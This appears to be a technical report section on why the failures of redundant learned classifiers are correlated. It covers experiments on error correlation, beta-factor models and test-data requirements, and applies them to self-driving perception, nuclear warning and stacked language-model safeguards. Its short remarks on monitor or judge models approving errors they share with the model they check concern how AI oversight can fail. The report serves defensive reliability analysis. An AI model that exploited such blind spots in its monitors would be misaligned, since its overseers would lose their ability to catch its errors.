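If separate training does not produce independent errors, developers could train for independence directly. Gottschalk and colleagues trained two letter classifiers together and added a penalty to the usual training objective. Whenever one network got an image wrong, the penalty rose with the probability the other assigned to the same wrong answer. A weight controlled how much the penalty counted relative to accuracy.

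A moderate weight lowered the error correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the two networks' combined answer by almost one percentage point from 93.5%, although each network alone became slightly less accurate. The largest weight lowered the correlation to below 0.3, but it also reduced average accuracy from more than 91% to about 72%. If two networks were each 72% accurate and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 7.8% of images, which is more than the 6.5% calculated for ordinary networks with a correlation of 0.71.

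The penalty is also a poor fit for safeguards. It applies only when two networks give the same wrong answer, but safeguards can also fail together by giving different wrong answers. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalizing the error correlation directly. This produced negative correlations but improved the group's performance less than the first penalty did.

Groups of five networks showed the same limit. Without a penalty, all five were wrong together on about 4% of the letters. The best listed penalty weight reduced this to 3%, while the largest raised it to 7% and reduced one network's accuracy to 39%.

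Teney and colleagues applied a penalty to their tumour-slide classifiers that pushes them to rely on different features. The penalty acts on what the classifiers base their answers on instead of on the errors in the training data, so it may be better suited to shifts that make one feature unreliable. But relying on different features protects a redundant system only if some classifier still works on the inputs where the others fail.

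### Different views of the same object

Among the networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained without a penalty, those with different sensors had the lowest overall error correlation. The researchers simulated the sensors by turning three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to five angles and flattening each view into an image. Each of five networks received a different view. The table compares these networks with five letter classifiers that all saw the same image. In both cases, the networks were trained separately and without a penalty. The final column is calculated from the accuracies.

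| Five networks | Average error rate | Average error correlation | All five wrong | All five wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, same image | 9% | 0.67 | 4% | 0.0006% |
| Digits, different views | 25% | 0.24 | 3% | 0.09% |

Each digit classifier made almost three times as many errors, but all five failed together slightly less often. The comparison is loose because the two tasks differ and Gottschalk and colleagues did not report a group that saw every digit from one angle, so the lower correlation might partly have another cause. The five classifiers' errors were still far from independent, with joint failures more than 30 times as common as the multiplication rule predicts. Adding the disagreement penalty gave no further benefit.

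Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary. The networks were small and the tasks were simple. All the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiments don't show how a distribution shift would affect the correlations.

### Models trained in very different ways

Most of these tests, like many earlier studies of ImageNet, used closely related networks. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) suggests that this may be why researchers kept finding such similar errors. The paper compares 82 models to test whether models trained more differently share fewer errors.

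They started from a ResNet-50 and paired it with models that differed from it in one of five ways. In order of increasing difference, the second model had:

1. a new random starting point
2. different training settings
3. a different architecture
4. a different training objective
5. a different large dataset for training

They then measured how often exactly one model in the pair was right. They mostly used models that were 74% to 78% accurate on ImageNet, so that differences in accuracy wouldn't distort the result. The share of images that only one model got right rose at each step, so the models' errors overlapped less.

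The model most unlike the ResNet-50 was ALIGN, which was trained on a separately collected set of captioned images and not on ImageNet. The two models were 76.5% and 75.5% accurate alone, and 83.4% accurate with their predictions combined. They were therefore both wrong on the same image at most about 17% of the time, assuming the combination is rarely right when both models are wrong. If their errors were independent, this would happen 5.8% of the time. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues describe the errors as "increasingly uncorrelated", which means only that the overlap shrank.

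The dataset also affected where each model did well. A version of CLIP, another model trained on captioned images, was stronger on human-made objects, and the ResNet-50 was stronger on nature. Models that differed only in architecture showed no such pattern. Adding a weaker model can still improve accuracy if its training was different enough. Combining a model that was 82.9% accurate with models that were at most 77.4% accurate raised accuracy to 86.7%.

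The order of the last two steps is less certain than the rest. Only two models were trained with a different objective, compared with twelve trained on a different dataset. The models whose errors overlapped least tended to differ in both objective and dataset, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the captioned images from the effect of learning from captions.

### Ensembles under distribution shift

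An ensemble, which combines several networks' answers into one, could still help more on shifted data if the networks' mistakes vary more on unfamiliar images. The ensemble would then lie above the accuracy line.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). Most of their ensembles averaged the predictions of four networks that shared an architecture and differed only in their starting values and the order of their training examples. They compared these ensembles with more than 200 single networks on shifted test sets that included CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 and ImageNet-V2.

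The ensembles lay on the same line as the single networks. They were more accurate than their members on both familiar and shifted data, but no more accurate on shifted data than a single network with the same accuracy on familiar data. If an ensemble raises accuracy on familiar data from 95% to 96%, its error rate on shifted images falls from 12.1% to 10.4% on the CIFAR-10.1 line. A larger single network with 96% accuracy on familiar data should do just as well. Abe and colleagues report the same result for ensembles that mixed architectures.

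The networks in an ensemble disagree more on shifted images, but single networks are also less certain about those images. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which single networks were equally uncertain, the disagreement was almost the same. Disagreement among the networks therefore gives little warning of a shift beyond what one network's own uncertainty gives.

The result is evidence against the idea that shift itself makes copies of one design more complementary. It doesn't show how often all four networks were wrong, because one confident wrong network can overrule a correct one when their predictions are averaged. For the same reason, an ensemble that averages predictions is not a redundant safeguard as defined here.

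### Which differences reduce shared errors most

The next table ranks the possible sources of difference by how much each seems to reduce shared errors, from least to most. The ranking is a judgement, because it combines experiments on different tasks.

| Source of difference | Effect on shared errors | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Smallest effect for Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues; no clear effect of the initialiser for Gottschalk and colleagues | Good, with an exception for pretrained models |
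| Architecture | Small for ImageNet models; none for small networks | Good for the direction, weak for the size |
| Separate samples from one source | Correlation down by about 0.1, with a loss of accuracy | Moderate; small networks only |
| Training objective | Larger than architecture | Weak; two models |
| Separately collected data | Largest effect among ImageNet models | Moderate; often changed along with the objective |
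| Sensor or viewpoint | Lowest correlation without a penalty, 0.24 | Weak; toy images and no matched comparison |

Architecture's low ranking fits the results of Geirhos and colleagues, who found that a DenseNet and a ResNet made the most similar errors. If two networks both learned from ImageNet labels, differences in their design are unlikely to make their errors independent, even if the networks come from different research groups.

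Random seeds were an exception in Saxena and colleagues' copies of CLIP, where different random starting values varied the mistakes on shifted data more than different samples of the training data did. Every copy shared the features that CLIP had already learned, and a sample from the same source probably added little new information. A hospital that gives two suppliers random halves of its own X-rays should therefore expect less benefit than one whose suppliers collected X-rays at different hospitals.

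The recent results concern language models and the code they write, so they apply to other classifiers only by analogy. In these results, the choice of model matters more than how people use it. Nogueira and colleagues found that the average excess of shared failures ranged from 0.80 for one pair of models to 2.40 for another, while changing the prompt style hardly affected it. But using different suppliers is not enough to make errors independent, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found in 2025 that models from different companies still shared many errors. When companies train on much the same public text, their datasets may be more like separate samples from one source than independently collected data.

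Using different sensors is the most promising way to make classifiers differ, but it is also the least tested here. Five views of one digit all come from the same object and use the same kind of image, whereas a camera and a radar unit respond to different physical signals. Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings do not carry over directly to such sensors, and leave open whether training for independence would help with them.

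## How far off is a failure probability obtained by multiplication?

Multiplying the failure rates of two learned classifiers can underestimate the probability that both fail by a factor of hundreds. For a given error correlation, the underestimate gets worse as the classifiers improve. It comes partly from operating conditions that change for both classifiers at once, partly from inputs that are hard for both, and partly from measuring the failure rates on familiar data. The examples below cover these causes one at a time. Where no source is named, the numbers are calculated from invented failure rates.

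### Conditions that change for both classifiers at once

Suppose two classifiers work side by side in a normal environment (set of operating conditions) 99% of the time and in a shifted one 1% of the time. Their errors are independent within each environment.

| Environment | Share of the time | Each classifier is wrong | Both are wrong | Contribution to joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
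| Shifted | 1% | 50% | 25% | 0.25% |
| Average | | 1.49% | 0.26% | |

Multiplying the average error rate of 1.49% by itself gives 0.022%, but the true joint failure rate is 0.26%, nearly 12 times higher. The product is too low because it assumes the classifiers' periods of high error are unrelated, when they coincide. About 96% of the joint failures happen in the 1% of the time when conditions are shifted.

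In general, let *w* be the share of the time when conditions are shifted, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the amounts by which the shift raises the two error rates. Then

joint failure rate − product of the average error rates = *w*(1 − *w*) × *d*₁ × *d*₂.

If both classifiers lose accuracy when conditions shift, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both positive and the multiplied figure is too low, even though the classifiers have nothing else in common. If one improves instead, as the thermal camera did at night in the earlier example, the multiplied figure is too high.

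By itself, accuracy on the line implies only this effect of shared conditions, which makes the calculation seriously wrong only when the shift is severe. On the CIFAR-10.1 line that Baek and colleagues fitted, an error rate of 1% becomes 4.1%. If a shift multiplies both classifiers' error rates by *r*, the product of their average rates is too low by a factor of at most (1 + *r*)²/(4*r*). For an *r* of 4.1 the limit is about 1.6, reached when about a fifth of the inputs are shifted. For the 50-fold rise in the example the limit is 13, and the example comes close to it.

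The damage grows quickly with the number of classifiers, though. The next table adds more classifiers with the same error rates.

| Number of classifiers | All fail, by multiplication | All fail, in truth | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.022% | 0.26% | 12 |
| 3 | 0.00033% | 0.125% | 380 |
| 4 | 0.000005% | 0.063% | 13,000 |

Each extra classifier divides the failure probability obtained by multiplication by 67 but only halves the true probability, because nearly all the remaining joint failures happen in shifted conditions, where a new classifier is wrong half the time.

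Physical equipment has the same problem. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of several gas detectors in one room, where rising humidity makes every detector more likely to fail, though usually not at the same moment. *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* (2022) describes two units in a satellite antenna system that share a common cause of failure, present with probability 10.8%. When it is present, the failure probability rises from 1.9% to 18.7% for one unit and from 1.3% to 14.3% for the other. If the units are otherwise independent, both fail with probability 0.31%, about three times the 0.10% obtained by multiplying their average failure probabilities.

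Rausand calls this approach explicit modelling, because the shared cause appears in the calculation as a separate event. It works only for causes that somebody has identified. For example, a hospital can include a change of scanner and estimate how often it will happen.

### Inputs that are hard for both classifiers

Errors can also overlap while conditions stay the same. If two classifiers have the same error rate *p* and an error correlation of ρ, rearranging the definition of error correlation gives

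joint failure rate = *p*² + ρ × *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the probability the multiplication rule gives, and the second is the part it omits. The results below are for two classifiers that each fail on one input in 1,000.

| Error correlation | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 500 |

If two classifiers each fail once in 1,000 inputs, a correlation of 0.01 between their failures makes joint failure 11 times as common as multiplication predicts. Gottschalk and colleagues call such a correlation extremely weak and say that values this low are rare in nature. The separately trained networks in their experiments had correlations between 0.24 and 0.74. Those networks were wrong on roughly 9% of inputs or more, so their correlations may not carry over to classifiers that fail once in 1,000.

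For a given correlation, multiplication underestimates the probability of joint failure by a larger factor when the classifiers are more accurate. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is too low by a factor of 5.5 if each classifier fails on one input in 10, about 50 if each fails on one in 100, and about 500 if each fails on one in 1,000. Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the classifiers. Cutting both error rates to a tenth cuts joint failure to a hundredth if the failures are independent, but only to about a tenth if the correlation stays at 0.5.

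The correlation between errors already reflects both shared conditions and shared hard inputs, so a designer shouldn't correct for them twice. In the example with normal and shifted conditions, the errors are independent within each condition, but their correlation over the whole period is about 0.16. Putting that value and the average error rate into the formula gives the correct joint failure probability of 0.26%. Measuring the correlation would require test data that contain normal and shifted inputs in the right proportions.

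### The beta-factor model

Engineers often face too many possible shared causes of failure to model each one. A simpler option is the beta-factor model, which Rausand describes as the most commonly used model of common-cause failure. It divides an item's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a shared cause, which disable all the redundant items together. β (beta) is the fraction of an item's failures that have a shared cause.

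Rausand defines beta using failure rates over time, but the same division works for failures per input. If each of *n* classifiers fails with probability *p*, then approximately

probability that all *n* fail = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

Adding classifiers shrinks the second term but not β*p*. The table shows how quickly this limits the benefit of adding more classifiers when each fails on one input in 1,000.

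| Beta | Two classifiers, joint failures per million | Three classifiers | Four classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 500 |

With a beta of 1%, adding a third classifier prevents one in 11 joint failures, and adding a fourth prevents almost none. With a beta of 10%, the ten AI safety techniques in the earlier example from Dung and Mai, which each fail one time in ten, would all fail together about 1% of the time, about as often as two independent techniques would.

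For two classifiers that rarely fail, beta and the error correlation are nearly equal, because each is close to the chance that one classifier fails given that the other has. The correlations can therefore be roughly compared with the beta values used in engineering. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions for choosing beta. According to Rausand, the checklist gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors, and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that process their signals. The lowest correlation among the separately trained networks, 0.24, is more than twice the highest value for sensors.

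The checklist covers topics such as physical separation, diversity of technology, staff training and control of temperature and humidity. Rausand does not list training data among the topics, although it seems to matter more than architecture for learned classifiers. A designer who filled in the checklist for two networks trained on the same photographs might therefore get a low beta because the networks were in separate cabinets and had separate maintenance staff.

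Rausand's general advice transfers better than the checklist's numbers. He separates the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected several items. He says that looking for coupling factors is the same as looking for similarities, such as a common design, software or location. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a strong coupling of this kind in software development, where generative models write, defend and test a program. It argues that if all three roles use the same kind of model, some defects will be hard to catch at any stage.

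A single beta can also be too crude when classifiers are similar in several ways. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), which covers control systems in nuclear power plants, gives each group of similar components its own beta and adds up the contributions. A designer could in principle use the same method to give a shared training set and a shared location separate betas, though someone would still have to estimate each one.

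A known weakness of the model is that it holds the total failure rate fixed, so lowering beta raises the rate of independent failures. Rausand finds this strange, because protecting equipment from a shared cause shouldn't make it fail more often for other reasons. He adds that analysts often forget to compensate. The C-factor model avoids the problem by defining the rate of shared failures as a fraction of the rate of independent ones.

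In this model, a shared cause always disables every item, which matters more for large groups of classifiers. A real shared cause might disable three classifiers out of five. The binomial failure rate model allows for this: when a shared shock occurs, each item fails independently with the same probability. In the earlier example of normal and shifted conditions, which has much the same form, each extra classifier still halved the joint failure rate. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) sets 31 different failure models to the same beta for pairs of components, so a beta measured on pairs doesn't determine how a larger group will fail.

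The five letter classifiers that Gottschalk and colleagues trained separately fall between the extremes. Each was wrong on about 9% of letters, and their average correlation of 0.67 implies that two of them would both be wrong on about 6.3%. A beta-factor model fitted to those pairs predicts that all five would be wrong on 6.2%, but the measured figure was 4%, so the three extra classifiers helped.

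### Error rates measured on familiar data

A designer often has only the error rates from an in-distribution test. If two networks are each 95% accurate on CIFAR-10, multiplying their error rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.25%. The accuracy line for CIFAR-10.1 predicts that each will be 87.9% accurate on the new images, an error rate of 12.1%. If the networks also agree on 87.9% of those images, the bounds from agreement put joint failure between 6.1% and 12.1%, at least 24 times the rate obtained by multiplication.

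This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The designer multiplies the familiar error rates without any allowance for shift.
- Both networks have exactly 95% familiar accuracy and lie exactly on the fitted line.
- Every input in use comes from the shifted source.
- Agreement on the shifted images equals accuracy.
- Any wrong label counts as a failure, and the system fails only when both networks are wrong.

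The assumption about agreement is the weakest, because pairs of networks with different designs usually don't meet it. The next table changes only how the two networks' errors overlap on the shifted images.

| Assumption about the shifted images | Joint failure | Compared with 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 1.5% | 6 times |
| The networks agree on 85% | 4.6% to 9.2% | 18 to 37 times |
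| They agree on 87.9%, equal to accuracy | 6.1% to 12.1% | 24 to 48 times |
| They agree on 88.6% | 6.4% to 12.1% | 26 to 48 times |

The last row uses the agreement line from Baek and colleagues for two networks that agree on 95% of familiar images. The rise in error rates accounts for a factor of about 6, and overlap between the networks' errors accounts for another factor of at least 4 when agreement equals accuracy.

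A designer could have found much of the discrepancy before the shift by counting joint failures on the original test set. If the networks agree on 95% of familiar images, they fail together on at least 2.5% of them, ten times the figure obtained by multiplication. The discrepancy would also be large without the assumption that every input is shifted. If only one input in 100 came from the shifted source, the networks would still fail together on at least about 2.5% of inputs, and nearly all of those failures would be on familiar images.

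### The data needed to show independence

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) aims for no more than one accident in a billion hours from causes such as sensing mistakes. It assumes that different sensing systems are approximately independent, which lets a developer validate them with much smaller data sets. The assumption only rules out errors that coincide much more often than independence predicts, since errors that coincide less often would do no harm. To support it, the paper says that some pairs of sensors make completely uncorrelated errors.

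Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that, under their most favourable assumptions, it would take 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly, with 95% confidence, that a car's perception system is safe enough. If the system consists of two independent subsystems, 52 million images are enough, and with three, 1.5 million. But if the errors of two subsystems have a correlation of 0.01, the requirement rises to 36.9 billion images, about 700 times as many as under independence.

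To keep most of the saving, the correlation has to be about as small as each subsystem's own error rate. Somebody then has to show that it is that small, and Gottschalk and colleagues work out what this would take. They suppose that the two subsystems really are independent and that the test shows a correlation of exactly zero, which is the best possible result. The number of labelled inputs needed to show that ρ is no larger than *p* is then about

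*z*²/*p*²,

where *z* is a point on the standard bell curve that depends on the desired confidence. But *p*² is the failure rate that the designer wants to claim for the whole system. Testing the whole system directly takes about 3/*p*² inputs at 95% confidence, provided no joint failure occurs, so proving independence first saves nothing.

The paper's formula describes a two-sided confidence interval, but its printed values of *z*², 2.706 and 13.831, are for a one-sided interval. The correct two-sided values are 3.84 and 15.14. The one-sided values arguably suit the purpose better, because only a positive correlation threatens the safety claim. The table gives the number of labelled inputs for two classifiers that each fail once in 1,000, with a target of one joint failure in a million.

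| Confidence | Direct test of the system | Test of the correlation, one-sided | Test of the correlation, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.0 million | 2.7 million | 3.8 million |
| 99.99% | 9.2 million | 13.8 million | 15.1 million |

The conclusion is the same with either set of values. Labelling three million images would cost between about €2.3 million and €67 million, at the €0.78 to €22.50 per image that Gottschalk and colleagues assume.

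The numbers are so large because joint failures are rare. Two independent classifiers with these error rates fail together once in a million inputs, and two with a correlation of 0.001 do so twice. Distinguishing these rates takes several million inputs with any statistical test. The formula may even underestimate the number of inputs needed, because it uses a bell-curve approximation that is unreliable when a test is likely to contain only about three joint failures. An exact calculation suggests that about six million inputs are needed if the independent pair fails together as often as expected.

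Weaker claims require far fewer test inputs. Suppose we already know that each classifier fails on one input in 1,000. The next table shows how many inputs we would have to test without a joint failure to support various limits on the correlation at 95% confidence. The last column gives the chance that two independent classifiers would have no joint failures in that test.

| Claim about the correlation | Joint failures per million, at most | Inputs needed | Chance that an independent pair passes |
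|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 500 | 6,000 | 99% |
| Below 0.1 | 101 | 30,000 | 97% |
| Below 0.01 | 11 | 270,000 | 76% |
| Below 0.001 | 2 | 1.5 million | 22% |
| Zero or negative | 1 | 3.0 million | 5% |

Every row is a direct test of the joint failure rate, with the correlation calculated afterwards. A designer with 30,000 suitable labelled inputs can rule out heavy overlap and claim a joint failure rate of about one in 10,000. Claiming a rate of one in a million takes a hundred times as much data.

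The test inputs also have to come from the conditions in which the system will work. The two classifiers in the first example fail independently in normal conditions, so even a very large test in those conditions would support a joint failure rate of 0.01%. The true rate is 26 times higher when the shifted conditions are included. For a similar reason, Gottschalk and colleagues doubt that it is practical to test weakly correlated subsystems separately when data change with time and place.

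### What a correlated second classifier still adds

A second classifier can still help even when multiplication gives the wrong failure probability. If two classifiers have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the second is right on a share (1 − ρ)(1 − *p*) of the inputs that the first gets wrong. When failures are rare, this share is close to 1 − ρ, so the second classifier catches about half of the first one's failures at a correlation of 0.5 and almost 30% at 0.71.

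In the example with normal and shifted conditions, adding the second classifier lowers the failure rate from 1.49% to 0.26%, preventing more than four in five failures. Dung and Mai prefer several layers of protection to one because no single AI safety technique is reliable enough.

If two classifiers each fail once in 1,000 and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second helps about as much as halving the error rate of the first. Improving the first might be the better choice, since a system that accepts an alarm from either classifier will raise more false alarms.

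Correlated classifiers can also reduce the amount of data needed for testing. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that the lowest correlation in their experiments would reduce it by at most a factor of ten. They consider this a moderate gain that developers might combine with other methods, but testing a self-driving car directly would still require far more data than is practical to collect.

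## Where are redundant learned classifiers relied on as separate safeguards?

Self-driving cars are the clearest case, and at least one supplier states that the miss rates of its perception subsystems can be multiplied to get the combined miss rate. Developers of language models also stack learned safeguards, but they usually don't claim that the miss rates multiply. In nuclear warning, the United States checks one kind of sensor against another, and learned classifiers could one day interpret the signals from both. In all three uses, the argument that the safeguards are independent is based mainly on how they are built, and much less on counts of how often they fail together.

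### Separate sensors in self-driving cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proposes meeting a target of one accident in a billion hours with three subsystems that use different technologies and vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Testing the whole system directly would require recording 3.3 million cars for a year, because an average American drives less than 300 hours a year.

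The vote can go wrong by missing a real danger or by reporting a "ghost", which might make the car brake hard in front of another vehicle. For each kind of mistake, they assume that any two subsystems satisfy

probability that both err ≤ *c* × probability that the first errs × probability that the second errs.

If *c* is 1, the two subsystems err together no more often than independent ones would. A majority vote of three subsystems fails only if at least two of them err, and there are three possible pairs. If each subsystem errs with probability at most *p*, the vote misses a danger with probability at most 3*cp*². The same bound applies to ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6*cp*². Because the bound uses only pairs, it holds even if the three subsystems are not independent as a group.

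The table shows how reliable each subsystem must be to meet the target, if we treat each hour of driving as one trial.

| Value of *c* | Each subsystem may make each kind of mistake at most once in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77,000 hours |
| 10 | 245,000 hours |
| 100 | 775,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 2.4 million hours |

The first row is close to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' figure of about 100,000 examples, compared with a billion for a direct test. The plan would still work with a moderate *c*, but *c* may be large. If two subsystems each err once in 100,000 hours, an error correlation of only 0.01 makes *c* about 1,000.

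They argue from physics that *c* is small, but do not measure it. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but a camera is likely to miss objects while lidar may detect objects that aren't there. They add that a car will slow down when its lidar makes these false detections, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do less harm.

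This is a good argument about the causes it covers, but each subsystem also interprets its signals with software, much of which is learned. A camera network and a lidar network might both fail to recognise an overturned lorry with an unfamiliar shape if neither was trained on anything similar.

Mobileye, the driving-technology company that Shashua heads, builds its perception system on the same principle. One subsystem uses only cameras and the other uses radar and lidar. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company has built a development car that drives on each subsystem alone. *True Redundancy* contrasts this with designs in which each sensor detects only some elements of the scene and the car combines them into one picture, so the sensors complement each other but none can take over the whole task.

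Mobileye explicitly claims on its safety methodology page that its two subsystems are independent. It multiplies their separate miss probabilities to get the chance that the car overlooks a critical object. The company says this reduces validation to tens of thousands of hours per subsystem. Mobileye says validation would otherwise take hundreds of millions of hours on one page, but millions in *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*. The larger figure fits the multiplication rule. If each subsystem fails in one hour out of 20,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 400 million hours.

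Mobileye also uses different algorithms within a subsystem. For example, the camera subsystem detects vehicles both by their appearance in a single image and by triangulating between several cameras. Low sun could still affect both methods, since both depend on cameras.

Mobileye's technical presentations state the assumption more carefully. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz show that if each of three sensors errs with probability ε and the errors are independent, a majority vote among them has an error rate of order ε². If ε is one in 1,000, the vote would err about three times in a million.

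A majority vote doesn't work for questions such as where the lane is, because three systems can give three different answers. The proposed alternative uses a primary system that predicts the lane, a guardian that checks the prediction, and a fallback that makes its own prediction. The car uses the fallback's prediction only if the guardian rejects the primary's. The car ends up with a wrong lane only if at least two of the three err, so the error rate is again of order ε² if their errors are independent. But if the guardian has learned to make the same mistakes as the primary, it will tend to approve them, much as language models acting as judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

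The same presentation describes two ways to make training cheaper. An automatic system labels recorded drives, and one large offline "teacher" network trains smaller networks for different products. If networks in both subsystems learned from the same automatic labels or the same teacher, an error in those labels or that teacher could affect both subsystems, even if their sensors differ. This is an inference about how such a design could fail, not a reported fault in Mobileye's cars.

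Mobileye no longer treats a low failure rate as enough. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a car to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and also to eliminate unreasonable risk. The added requirement does not make it easier to prove that a car fails as rarely as human drivers.

### What a small voting experiment measured

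Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested the simplest redundant design by running two networks on the same handwritten digits. The system accepted the networks' answer if they agreed and otherwise reported that it was undecided, so the dangerous outcome was agreement on a wrong digit.

The table covers two of their pairs. The first was two fully connected networks that differed only in the precision of their internal signals. The second was a fully connected network and a convolutional one. The "both wrong" columns are calculated from the rates Doran and Reif report.

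| Pair | Error rates | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 1.60% and 1.51% | 1.26% | 0.024% | 1.12% |
| Fully connected and convolutional | 1.60% and 0.42% | 0.25% | 0.007% | 0.19% |

Two nearly identical networks gave little protection because the second exposed less than a third of the first's errors. The mixed pair did much better, but its two networks were still wrong together about 37 times as often as independent networks would have been. The convolutional network shared about 60% of its errors with the weaker one.

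Some of the digits may have been illegible, and both networks saw the same image, so the experiment does not test Mobileye's case for using different sensors. The closest evidence is still the toy experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, in which the errors of networks with different views of a digit were less correlated than those of the other networks but far from independent.

### Common causes in BMW's framework

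Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) start from the same assumption as Mobileye but then take steps to correct it. Their *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

In one paper's introductory example, a camera, a lidar and a radar vote on whether to brake for a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. After allowing for the small sample, the paper estimates miss rates of about one, two and three in 1,000. It assumes independence "in this first analysis" because the sensors use different technologies, and calculates that the vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Supporting that figure directly would take about 100,000 successful stops, so the assumption reduces the testing needed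 by a factor of 100.

The full framework drops this assumption. It simulates many encounters from a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and makes the road slippery. A model that treats detection and braking as unrelated could therefore underestimate the risk, because late detections tend to coincide with long stopping distances.

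If a factor seems too weak to matter but affects several channels of a redundant system, Werling and colleagues also recommend keeping it in the model, because it can still make the channels fail together.

Whether engineers find such factors depends on how they design their tests. In one example with invented data, a team measures how far away a sensor detects a vehicle partly blocking the lane. The team first changes one factor at a time, starting from low values, and after 100 runs finds no effect of the other vehicle's angle. The team then tries all combinations of the factors in 96 runs and finds an effect. The first design missed it because the angle matters only when the car is driving fast, and the team had never changed the angle at high speed.

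The numbers in these examples illustrate the method and don't measure how much the failures of BMW's own sensors overlap. The model also leaves out any cause that nobody has thought of or found in data.

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort faults in cameras, lidar and radar into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, in which several causes combine. They find that public datasets of difficult driving conditions concentrate on weather, and that earlier studies paid little attention to combined faults. The physical argument that sensors fail independently is strongest for weather, because it affects each sensor differently. Those differences would not protect against a faulty software update that reaches every sensor.

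Some designs aim for redundant channels that differ in method as well as in sensor. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes combining several AI perception models with a separate path that uses no AI, which it describes as adding "conceptual independence". A path that works differently may well fail on different inputs, but only counting joint failures can show how often it does.

### Two kinds of sensor in nuclear warning

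The United States seeks to confirm a missile attack with two physically different kinds of sensor, a practice called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground-based radars detect the missile later in its flight.

This arrangement is redundant against false alarms, because both kinds of sensor must wrongly indicate an attack before a false warning is confirmed. It is not redundant against missed attacks, because the warning goes unconfirmed if either kind of sensor misses a real one.

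Sensors that work on different physical principles can catch each other's errors. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported American missile launches after sunlight reflected off high clouds. The reflection would not have produced a missile track on radar. But errors can also arise downstream of the sensors. In November 1979, American warning displays showed data from a test scenario as a real attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip generated false missile counts. Both times, officers checked with the sensor sites and found no attack.

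A second sensor also can't determine a real rocket's purpose. In 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile. An infrared satellite with a clear view would have detected the rocket too, so the two sensors could have agreed while their operators mistook it for a missile.

Analysts have discussed machine learning for early warning for some years, including in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a 2019 collection that Vincent Boulanin edited for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. American officials have mostly addressed who makes the decisions, but keeping a person in charge does not make the warnings that reach that person independent. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would help commanders make decisions but must never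 decide for them. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The risk from shared training data is inferred from the experiments on other classifiers, not from tests of any warning system. Developers could train on recordings of missile tests, space launches and conventional missile strikes, but they would have to simulate a large nuclear attack because nobody has recorded one. If one simulator produced both the infrared and the radar examples, both classifiers would learn its assumptions about the number of missiles and their flight paths. Both could then classify an unusual but harmless series of launches as an attack if it matched those assumptions.

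Developers could test for false alarms on years of real recordings in which no attack took place. But most of those recordings would be uneventful and contain few of the ambiguous launches on which the classifiers might fail together. Developers would have no recordings of real attacks to test whether the classifiers miss them.

### One in a billion and one in a million

Nuclear weapons themselves have to meet some of the best-known numerical safety requirements. The requirements in the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* limit the probability of a nuclear detonation before the weapon receives the signals that enable it.

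| Environment | Maximum probability of premature nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal, such as storage and transport | One in a billion over a weapon's lifetime |
| Abnormal, such as a fire or a crash | One in a million per accident or exposure |

These limits apply to the weapon's hardware, not to warning systems or AI. Engineers meet them partly with "strong links", which block electrical energy until they receive a specific signal, and "weak links", which fail early in a fire and leave the weapon unable to detonate. The safety case depends on the order in which heat disables these parts, and engineers can study that order by heating them.

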